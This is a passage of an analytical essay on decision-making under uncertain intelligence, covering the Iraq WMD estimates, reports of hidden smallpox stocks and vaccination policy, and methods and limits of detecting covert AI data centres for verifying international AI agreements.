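The group found few weapons. Its first leader, David Kay, resigned in January 2004 and told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its stocks. His successor, Duelfer, reported the same months later. The group found evidence of low-level research on biological weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraq war*, but Duelfer did not think Saddam Hussein's remaining ambition to rearm included them. The Arms Control Association reported that Iraq was also developing missiles and drones that exceeded the permitted range, though Saddam had no plans to arm them with banned weapons while sanctions lasted. In April 2005, two and a half years after the estimate, Duelfer wrote that the search had "gone as far as feasible", according to Salon's *The search for WMDs?* (2005).

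The search cost far less than the war. Before the invasion, the White House economic adviser Lawrence Lindsey suggested a war might cost $100–200 billion, and the budget director, Mitch Daniels, put it at $50–60 billion. The Congressional Research Service later counted $815 billion in American spending on Iraq up to 2014. In 2008 the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes estimated the full cost at $3 trillion, including care for veterans and damage to the wider economy. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that the wars in Iraq and Syria would cost the United States about $2.9 trillion by 2050. Britain spent at least £9.2 billion. The Chilcot Inquiry said that at least 150,000 Iraqis had died by July 2009, most of them civilians.

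The bad estimate does not fully explain this spending, because the American government had several reasons for wanting to remove Saddam. President Bush said in July 2004 that the invasion had been right even though nobody had found the stockpiles.

### The dispute over political pressure

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce analysts into changing their judgements. The presidential commission on Iraq intelligence agreed in 2005, but thought analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged scepticism.

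Paul Pillar, the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2006 that asking analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, as the investigators had done, would reveal only the crudest pressure. In his account, analysts knew which conclusions the administration would welcome. Officials kept asking for work on the same suspicions, so the agencies produced more of it, and a paper that supported the case for war got through review more easily than one that did not. He also argued that the administration had decided on war for other reasons and used the intelligence to win support. Nobody in the administration asked him to assess what might follow an invasion until a year after it began.

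Pillar is persuasive about how the decision was made. According to the record of a Downing Street meeting on 23 July 2002, the head of MI6 reported that Washington now saw military action as inevitable, more than two months before the agencies completed the estimate. But this does not prove that pressure caused the estimate's errors. As Jervis points out, some of the worst mistakes came before the push for war. The most likely explanation is that the agencies made most of their mistakes honestly, and that the political climate gave them little reason to look for them.

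British investigators made a similar distinction. In 2004, Lord Butler found no deliberate distortion, but thought the government's dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence. In 2016, Chilcot found no evidence that Downing Street had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but concluded that Tony Blair had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. Blair had written to Bush in July 2002, "I will be with you, whatever." The intelligence may not have been the reason for that commitment, but it was central to his case to Parliament for war.

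### How the estimates came out too high

Planners have good reason to consider the worst case, but it is a mistake to pass on a number chosen for safety as a forecast. The error grows if analysts choose a cautious value at every step. Suppose an analyst estimates the number of deployed missiles by multiplying the number of factories, the output of each and the share of missiles deployed. For each figure, he picks a value with only a 10% chance of being too low. If the three figures are independent and about equally uncertain in percentage terms, the chance that his total is too low is only around 1%. He may still describe the total as cautious, and a minister may plan as though it were likely.

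American officials repeated the mistake long after the missile gap. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld concluded that several countries could build ICBMs within five years. The Arms Control Association notes that the following year, the intelligence agencies separated what was possible from what was likely, but put the alarming possibilities first. One was that Iran could test an ICBM in the second half of the next decade, but Iran did not test one in that period.

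An agency may also gain from a high estimate of an enemy's weapons. Kaplan points out that more Soviet missiles meant more American bombers and missiles for the Air Force, while the CIA had no missile program to promote. This does not show that the Air Force was insincere. The Army and Navy also had an interest in low estimates, because a smaller Soviet force weakened the case for the Air Force's budget, and their estimates happened to be closer to the truth. Knowing an agency's motive helps an outsider guess whether its estimate is too high or too low, but he still has to look at its evidence. Budgets also explain little of the errors over Iraq.

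In all three cases, analysts paid more attention to what a rival could build than to whether it had chosen to build it. The Soviet Union could have deployed more of its first missile, Germany had scientists and uranium, and Iraq could have resumed making mustard gas. Each government had reasons to hold back that its opponents did not know about or did not take seriously enough. The count of Soviet missile tests was useful because it measured what the Soviets were doing, whereas an estimate based on factory space would have been the same whether or not they were using the factories.

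None of these programmes had a deadline for reviewing whether the original threat still justified the cost. The agencies revised their missile estimates almost every year, but no rule required the government to reconsider its purchases when the numbers fell. McNamara did avoid buying missiles in advance for the worst case. He proposed enough factory capacity to make more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month, so that the United States could expand its force if satellites showed a larger Soviet one. New missiles would be working about 26 months after they were ordered, and he was confident of having that much warning.

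The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that people had learned the wrong lesson from the missile gap. The United States then underestimated future Soviet deployments for far longer than the roughly three years it had expected a gap, he wrote, and during those same years more people came to believe that it always exaggerated the threat. American spending on strategic forces also fell from its 1956–1961 level. If he was right, a government that responded to the missile gap by lowering every later estimate would have made its next forecasts worse.

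## When acting before confirmation is justified

A government with an unconfirmed report of a hidden weapon can prepare for the threat, wait, or check first. It doesn't have to believe the report to prepare. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, and a small precaution against a terrible weapon can make sense even if the weapon probably doesn't exist.

### The threshold and the value of a check

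Call the cost of acting C, the loss from an unmet threat L, and the share of that loss that acting would prevent e. If the probability that the threat is real is p, waiting costs pL on average. Acting costs C for certain, plus p(1 − e)L for the part of the loss that it can't prevent. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C / (eL)

Suppose that acting does 10 units of harm, an unmet threat does 200, and acting prevents half of the threat's harm. Acting is then justified if the probability that the report is true exceeds 10 / (0.5 × 200), or 10%. At a probability of 20%, the expected harm is 40 if the government waits and 30 if it acts, so it should act even though the report is probably false.

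A government would do better still if it acted only after a perfect check confirmed the threat. In one case out of five, it would lose 10 by acting and another 100 from the remaining damage. In the other four, it would lose nothing. Its average loss would be 22, compared with 30 if it acted without checking, so the check is worth up to 8 if the delay does no harm. That 8 is the loss of 10 from acting multiplied by the 80% chance that acting would have been unnecessary.

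A check is worth most when the probability is at the threshold, where acting and waiting are equally good. In this example it is worth 9 at a probability of 10%, but only about 1 at 90% or at 1%. Real checks are imperfect. If a search has an 80% chance of finding the stockpile, the formula for empty searches gives a probability of about 5% after a failed search, which is low enough to wait. The average loss from checking first is then 25.6, so the search is worth 4.4.

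Even a small doubt makes it worth checking before a very expensive action. Before the invasion of Iraq, the White House budget director expected the war to cost $50–60 billion. If the government was 90% sure about the weapons and had no other reason for war, a perfect check would have been worth at least $5 billion, more than 300 times the annual cost of UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. The inspectors could not offer a perfect check, but even a far less reliable one would have been worth their budget. However, a check is worth nothing to a government that will act whatever the result, and the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting Saddam Hussein gone.

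### Delay, irreversibility and the other side's reaction

Checking takes time, and late preparations usually prevent less of the loss. In the example, if waiting for the result cuts the preventable share of the loss from 50% to 40%, checking first costs 26 on average and is still better than acting at once. If waiting cuts the share to 30%, checking first is no longer better. A government that wants to skip the check should therefore be able to say what it would lose by waiting.

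Acting early is less risky if the government can undo part of what it did. It can resell equipment or cancel an order, but it can't reverse an invasion. If, after learning that the report was false, it could recover 5 of the 10 it had spent, the threshold would fall from 10% to about 5%.

Acting on a false report may also frighten the accused state into building the weapon it did not have. If that adds 30 to the first government's losses, the threshold rises to 31%, and at a probability of 20% waiting becomes the better choice. This danger is much greater with an air strike on a weapons plant or an AI project than with a purchase of medicine. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack set off that effort, though others think Saddam would have sought a bomb anyway.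 Some precautions have the opposite effect. A vaccine, for example, reduces what an enemy gains by releasing a virus.

### The reports of hidden smallpox

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, now have permission to keep the virus. In November 2002 the Washington Post reported that the CIA believed four countries had secret stocks, according to CIDRAP News' *CIA believes four nations have secret smallpox virus stocks, report says* (2002). The newspaper's unnamed sources described the evidence as very strong for Russia, good for Iraq and France, and medium for North Korea.

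The case that Iraq had smallpox virus included a freeze-drier labelled "smallpox", which a UN inspector found in 1995, and a document that listed smallpox among the vaccines given to Iraqi troops. These were weak clues, because a country that made smallpox vaccine but had no smallpox virus could easily have owned both. Manufacturers freeze-dry the vaccine, and a scientist who worked on the order later told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq's health ministry had urgently ordered 3.5 million doses in 1980.

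A former Soviet scientist also told American officials that his country had transferred smallpox technology to Iraq in the early 1990s. No one had confirmed this, which made it much weaker evidence. Officials had been unable to verify reports that a Russian scientist had supplied Iraq with the virus, according to Fox News' *Saddam's Smallpox Samples May Come From 1970s Outbreak*.

France denied having any smallpox virus and said its vaccine research used only authorised animal samples. Donald Henderson, who had led the WHO's eradication campaign and was now advising the US health department, suggested that someone might have mistaken French vaccine for the virus. The same thing had recently happened with Swiss vaccine, according to Government Executive's *HHS official says threat of smallpox attack low* (2002). The vaccine contains a different live virus, so an informant who heard that a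 laboratory was storing "smallpox" could have made an honest mistake.

The reports about North Korea were older and also second-hand. Russia's foreign intelligence service reported in 1993 that the country was doing military research on smallpox. A 1994 US Defense Intelligence Agency report quoted an unnamed source who said Russian scientists had supplied samples, according to Fox News' *U.S. Suspects Smallpox in Four Nations*. An analyst would have needed to know whether these claims had a common origin before treating them as independent evidence.

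### What the search of Iraq found

The Iraq Survey Group investigated the smallpox claim after the invasion. In its volume *Biological Warfare* (2004), it concluded that Iraq had intended to develop smallpox as a weapon before 1991 and had people and equipment capable of working with the virus. It found no evidence that Iraq had kept or acquired the virus.

The suspicion about Iraq's intention was well founded. In 1990 the virologist Hazim Ali began a military programme on viruses and chose camelpox, a relative of smallpox that rarely infects people. A senior weapons official told the Survey Group that the camelpox work was practice for smallpox. Hazim grew camelpox in chicken eggs, but by his account the programme ended on 17 January 1991, the day the air war began.

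The Survey Group could not rule out a forgotten or hidden vial of smallpox. Iraq's last outbreak was in 1972, and in 1978 the country told the WHO that it had destroyed its remaining samples, but nobody independent checked. A former adviser to Iraq's health minister was "90% certain" that Saddam had not destroyed the last ones. Almost a dozen highly trained Iraqi virologists could offer no direct information about any samples. The best place to look was the collection at Baghdad's public health laboratory, but looters had reportedly emptied it after the invasion. A freeze-dried sample can last for decades and fits in a pocket. The search is therefore strong evidence against a smallpox weapons programme in Iraq after 1991, but only moderate evidence against a surviving sample.

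The claims about Russia, North Korea and France remain unresolved. The Survey Group's findings provide little direct evidence about these countries, which nobody has searched in this way. The claim about Russia was much more likely to be true from the start, because the Soviet Union had produced smallpox virus by the ton. The claim about France looks weaker than it did in 2002, because officials had graded the evidence about France and Iraq similarly, and the evidence about Iraq proved poor.

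Even a confirmed vial of smallpox would not have shown that a government was planning an attack, because a government can hold an undeclared stock without knowing it, as the United States did for decades. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom at an American government research campus in Maryland found six vials of smallpox virus that had apparently been there since the 1950s, and some of the virus was still alive.

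### Buying vaccine and vaccinating people

The US government had begun preparing well before the Post's story. In November 2001, after the September 11 attacks and the mailing of letters containing anthrax, it ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine for $428 million. With its other orders and existing stocks, that would be enough for every American.

Even a small chance of an outbreak could justify this purchase. Suppose the vaccine would save 50,000 lives in a major outbreak, and a government is willing to spend $5 million to save a life. Preventing those deaths would be worth $250 billion, so the purchase makes sense if the chance of such an outbreak exceeds about 0.2%. The vaccine would also work wherever the virus came from, so the government did not need to know which of the four reports was true. German health officials reasoned similarly in August 2002. They cited intelligence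 about virus in Iraq, North Korea and Russia and urged the immediate purchase of millions of doses, according to a German newspaper report summarised by da Fonseca-Wollheim (2003).

Vaccinating people in advance was a harder decision, because the vaccine occasionally kills. It can prevent or weaken the disease if people receive it within a few days of exposure, so a government with a full stockpile of vaccine loses less by waiting for a first case.

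Bozzette and colleagues (2003), in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, compared the deaths that vaccination would cause with those it would prevent. They estimated that vaccinating health workers in advance would kill 25 people across the United States. On average, it would prevent more deaths than it caused if the probability of an attack on a single building exceeded 22%, or if the probability of a highly damaging attack on airports exceeded 0.2%. Dividing 25 by each threshold gives the number of deaths that vaccination would prevent in the model if the attack happened, about 110 for the building and 12,500 for the airports.

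Vaccinating the public as well as health workers would cause 482 deaths. The model predicted 54,728 deaths from the airport attack if officials isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts only afterwards. Even if vaccinating everyone in advance prevented all of those deaths, the chance of such an attack would have to exceed 0.9% for vaccination to prevent more deaths than it caused, and the realistic threshold would be higher. Bozzette and colleagues therefore favoured vaccinating health workers unless any attack was very unlikely, but vaccinating the public only if a national attack or several attacks were likely.

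These thresholds are probabilities of an attack, which are much lower than the probability that a country has the virus. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 50% chance that Iraq had smallpox, a 2% chance that it would use the virus against the United States if so, and a 20% chance that such an attack would be highly damaging. Multiplying these gives 0.2%, exactly the threshold for vaccinating health workers. An official who heard only that the evidence on Iraq was "good" could not have worked out whether the risk was above or below that threshold.

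### The campaign of 2002–2003

On 13 December 2002, President Bush announced that the government would offer the smallpox vaccine to health and emergency workers. The first phase aimed to reach about 500,000 people in 30 days, and the second up to 10 million, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005). Vaccination began on 24 January 2003. By the end of the year, only 39,213 civilians had been vaccinated, about 8% of the first-phase target, according to CDC's *Adverse Events Following Civilian Smallpox Vaccination*. The armed forces, which could order personnel to be vaccinated, vaccinated about 455,000, according to Relias Media's *IOM*.

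Civilian vaccinations had reached 3,000 to 5,000 a week by late March, when two civilians and one member of the military died of heart attacks after vaccination. The weekly number then fell below 1,500, and to a few hundred by the end of April. Later research found that the vaccine had not raised the rate of heart attacks, and that three such deaths were no more than expected among so many people. But doctors had also seen cases of heart inflammation, which the vaccine probably did cause, at least among soldiers.

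Of the 37,901 civilians who received the smallpox vaccine by October 2003, 822 had adverse reactions, mostly itching, pain or a rash, according to California Healthline's *Studies Examine Adverse Events in Government Smallpox Vaccine Program*. One hundred cases were serious, about one for every 380 people vaccinated, though some of these people would have fallen ill without the vaccine. More than 75,000 doses expired unused.

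The heart problems cannot explain the whole shortfall, because at 5,000 people a week the first phase would have taken nearly two years. The Institute of Medicine found that health workers doubted they needed the vaccine. The government told them it had no sign of an imminent attack, but would not share the security assessment behind the campaign. Congress did not enact a plan to compensate people harmed by the vaccine until April. A nurse could reasonably refuse in these circumstances even if the campaign was good policy. She bore the vaccine's risk herself, while much of the benefit would go to patients who needed hospitals to stay open during an outbreak.

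A limited campaign for health workers was defensible if officials thought the chance of a major attack was above 0.2%. The 30-day deadline needed a further reason, since there was no sign of an imminent attack. The coming war with Iraq might have been one, because Saddam would have been more likely to use any virus he had if he was about to lose power. But in that case the government's own plans would have partly caused the danger, and officials never gave this reason for the deadline.

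### The Soviet programme behind a civilian front

Governments have also waited too long. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to make medicines. Soviet factories were turning the smallpox virus into a weapon while the rest of the world was giving up vaccination against it.

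Western governments had some evidence of the programme. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. American intelligence suspected an accident there, and in the 1980s the US government openly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but it had little idea of the programme's size.

The evidence was easy to discount. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax infects livestock. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, thought the explanation might well be true. Analysts could not tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant in satellite images, and the treaty did not provide for inspections. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value, and many experts therefore saw little reason for the Soviets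 to want them.

In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons that had fallen as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were mostly bee droppings, and this apparent false alarm gave people who remembered it a reason to distrust the next accusation. After 1991, by contrast, American analysts were too ready to believe that Iraq had another weapons programme because they had missed an earlier one.

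The West learned how large the Soviet programme was from people who had run it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described work on plague and other diseases. British officers could question him directly, whereas the CIA could not interview Curveball until a year after the invasion of Iraq. In January 1991 British and American specialists visited four Soviet sites, where their hosts insisted the research was defensive. One host, Biopreparat's deputy head Ken Alibek, came to the United States in 1992 and confirmed the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it the same year. Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk and showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

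Some of Alibek's claims about later research are still disputed, and a defector who was right about one programme can be wrong about others. But in the 1980s the suspicions were already strong enough to justify keeping a large stock of vaccine, which would have threatened nobody.

### Iraq before the Gulf War

Iraq's nuclear programme was also partly visible before 1991. In March 1990 British and American customs officers intercepted Iraq-bound electrical parts suitable for nuclear detonators. Analysts knew that Saddam wanted a bomb but badly underestimated his progress. According to an assessment quoted in *Case Study*, Iraq "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected".

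The regular inspections were falsely reassuring because international inspectors kept finding Iraq's declared reactor fuel in place at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, while scientists worked secretly in other buildings there that the inspectors had no right to enter. Iraq was also enriching uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the Americans had used in the Manhattan Project and then dropped as wasteful. Few analysts expected anyone to choose such an old method. American planners began the air war with two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later identified more than twenty. A defector revealed the calutrons after the war, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks removing them while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

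The coalition had not confirmed Iraq's biological weapons either, but it took better precautions against them. About 150,000 American troops received anthrax vaccine. By January 1991 Iraq had more than 100 bombs and at least 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents, and Saddam had authorised their use against Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces, according to *Biological Warfare*. He never used them, so nobody knows how many lives the vaccine would have saved. Vaccinating the troops was still a sensible response to a report that turned out to be true.

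### Does a small chance of catastrophe justify any expense?

If L is large enough, C/(eL) falls below any given probability, so even the slightest chance of catastrophe can seem to justify any expense. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney took a similar view in November 2001, saying that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

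Cheney was right that a 1% chance of a nuclear attack deserves a serious response, but it deserves a smaller one than a certain attack would. A government certain of an attack could sensibly spend up to the full loss that the spending would prevent, while at 1% it should spend no more than a hundredth of that loss.

Critics of the precautionary argument object that it would justify acting on every rumour. An informant can easily make his story more frightening, so if a larger possible loss always justifies more spending, the agency will spend most on its wildest source. Defenders can reply that analysts should assign larger claims a lower probability, since large programmes leave more traces and liars have reason to exaggerate. This is correct in principle, but it requires analysts to judge tiny probabilities accurately. Suppose the threshold for acting is a probability of 0.1% and the true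 probability is 0.01%. Hardly anyone with only a few second-hand reports could tell the difference, yet a government that acted would on average spend ten times as much as it saved.

Drastic action also carries its own small chance of catastrophe. In 1991 Saddam seems to have intended to use his biological weapons if his leadership was in danger, so an attempt to overthrow him and remove the weapons could have led him to use them. If any chance of catastrophe justified any sacrifice to prevent it, that would justify both attacking him and doing almost anything to avoid an attack. Choosing between the two requires comparing the probabilities of catastrophe.

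The precautionary argument is much stronger for stockpiling vaccine than for invading Iraq, because a vaccine stockpile provokes nobody and protects against every source of the virus. If ten separate reports each imply a 0.1% chance of an outbreak, together they imply a chance of about 1%. One stockpile covers all of that risk, while invading Iraq could have removed only Iraq's share.

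## How a hidden AI data centre can be found

A vial of smallpox virus fits in a pocket, but 10,000 AI chips need a building, about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity and a cooling plant that can remove the same amount of heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 70 MW for the chips alone and 150 MW with their servers and network switches. A government can often check a second-hand report of a site this large by satellite, without anyone's permission, but it can do much less to check a report of 100 chips in a shed.

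### The physical signs of a large site

The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that surveys the world's largest AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image. Rectangular cooling units with fans on top stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls, and a substation connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

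Some data centres lack one or more of these features. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors, and water-cooled chillers usually are. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

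Building a data centre takes months or years, and free satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Because satellite companies keep old images, an analyst who receives a tip today can also see what stood on the spot a year ago. Images taken before Syria's reactor was bombed helped inspectors identify it. Old images are less helpful if the owner has moved chips into an existing building.

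Building a data centre also leaves records. In the United States, data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and Epoch AI gets much of its information from such documents. A state that is hiding a site won't publish the permit, but it may find it harder to control what its suppliers know. Baker and colleagues note that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so the companies that sell these components could help reveal an undeclared site. They also suggest checking that declared data centres have no hidden rooms.

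Infrared images may show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips that run and need cooling around the clock can keep a building's temperature within a narrow range. But they think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings.

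### A test of satellite detection

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), it found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The sample therefore had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW figure on this one analysis. They acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public research describes.

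They do not report how many sites above 10 MW were in the sample, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. A program that misses a quarter of such sites would still have about a 6% chance of finding them all if there were ten, but a negligible chance if there were a hundred.

They also don't report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. In a search of a whole country, these errors could matter more than the sites it missed. Suppose a country has 50,000 large buildings, five of them hidden data centres, and the program finds all five but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 505 buildings, of which only about one in a hundred would be a hidden data centre, and analysts would have to examine all of them by other means.

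A second-hand report can make this search much easier. If an informant names a district with 50 large buildings, the same error rate would produce a false flag in only about two searches out of five. Even a mediocre source can be valuable if he names a specific place, because analysts can then check his claim against satellite images.

### Estimating what a site contains

Once Epoch AI has found a data centre, it estimates the site's capacity from the cooling equipment. Analysts identify the type of unit, count the fans and measure their diameter, then apply a formula based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gave almost exactly the same figure.

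Epoch AI uses the cooling capacity to estimate how much power the computers can draw. It then divides that figure by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server to estimate the number of chips. It usually infers the type of chip from what the owner is known to have bought. Epoch AI's own analysis found that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an estimate of 100 MW usually means a true value between about 70 and 140 MW. The equipment's specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two, although Epoch AI has not seen an error that large when it has identified the equipment correctly.

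Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. They reduce this risk by comparing sources. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147.

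The survey covers an estimated 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In November 2025 the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI learns of many sites from company announcements and the news, and the owners of these sites are not hiding them, so the 46% does not measure the chance of finding a hidden site. The group concentrates on very large and recent sites, most of them in the United States, so the other 54% is not necessarily secret.

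Even a well-documented site may have an unknown user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (updated in September 2026) estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s, but labels its use by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, "speculative". Companies often rent computing capacity under secret contracts, and a site's cooling towers look the same whether its chips are used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers.

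Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that analysts can learn little from satellite images about the number or type of chips in a building or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images are still useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. At both sites it studied, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, it found discrepancies between the images and companies' announcements. Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling, but they were right about the chips, which analysts still have to infer from other information.

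### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how these signs become less noticeable as a site gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of large towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual. But this kind of cooling plant is only economical above 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites use equipment that is also common on other buildings.

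| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide above that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the country's airspace and, like satellites, can photograph only the outside of the building.

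Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres use almost as much power at night as during the day, which distinguishes them from most commercial buildings but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A data centre that draws 0.1 MW is indistinguishable from millions of other businesses. Inspectors would need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, and a site that generates its own power would not appear in them. When available, the records complement satellite images well, because a building that looks ordinary but draws 10 MW day and night is worth investigating.

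The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the site, so intercepting outside communications may reveal little. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from cooling equipment, even when it is underground, but only from close by. They can help confirm a report about a particular place but are no use for searching a whole country.

All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, a range they describe as very uncertain. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that has proposed Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China. Its *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty"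 about them.

The formula for empty searches shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a satellite search finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of finding the site, the probability that it exists falls to 9%. If concealment cut the chance of detection to 30%, the probability falls only to 41%. For a site with 100 H100-equivalents, the search would hardly change the probability. These detection rates are invented, because nobody has published a test against sites that someone was trying to hide.

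Better chips will also make a given amount of computing harder to find, because it will need less power. The Omaha site now needs 237 MW for its 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents using 395 MW, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate, the computers for 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4.4 MW, which is in the range where Clymer's sample had no sites. The assumption that 10,000 H100-equivalents are always visible could therefore be out of date within two years.

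### What a treaty could forbid but not see

Most proposed agreements on AI would limit the number of operations in a training run, but satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment. The level of the limit determines whether a forbidden run would need a site that satellites can detect.

Running at 40% of their top speed at 16-bit precision, 1,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. The strictest limit on training in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which these chips would reach in 29 days. Another proposal has a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>, and two have limits of 10<sup>27</sup>.

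| H100s | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

The calculation assumes that the chips run without interruption and that the network between them is fast enough to sustain 40%. Many developers now train at 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed, so the real times could be about half as long.

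A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would be fairly easy to police by satellite, because a developer would need close to 100,000 H100s to break it within a year. It would be harder to police a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which a site with 1,000 H100s could exceed in a month. From above, that site's cooling equipment might look like a supermarket's. A 90-day run on 10,000 H100s would reach about 30 times the lower limit, at a site that satellites might only just be able to detect.

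The limit is lower because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A limit set high enough for violations to be visible today might therefore allow a dangerous model in a few years. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that owners could declare. Even so, 1% of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips would be enough for 200 sites with 1,000 chips each.

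Negotiators faced a similar problem with nuclear tests in 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections were needed to compensate. According to War on the Rocks, the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement could forbid only what satellites can see, or set a stricter limit and rely on other evidence to enforce it.

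### Underwater and underground sites

Baker and colleagues cite underwater data centres as a case where the usual methods would work poorly. Such sites exist on a small scale. Microsoft kept a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company runs commercial capsules off the island of Hainan. The Orkney capsule used 0.24 MW. Teague and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, and nobody has independently verified a capsule that powerful.

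They conclude that electricity and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would have one about every half-hour. Servers in Microsoft's capsule failed about an eighth as often as those on land, but a sealed capsule does not prevent faults in the optical connections between chips, which technicians often fix by hand. An operator could install a lot of spare equipment instead of relying on repairs, but this would be very expensive and involve long delays.

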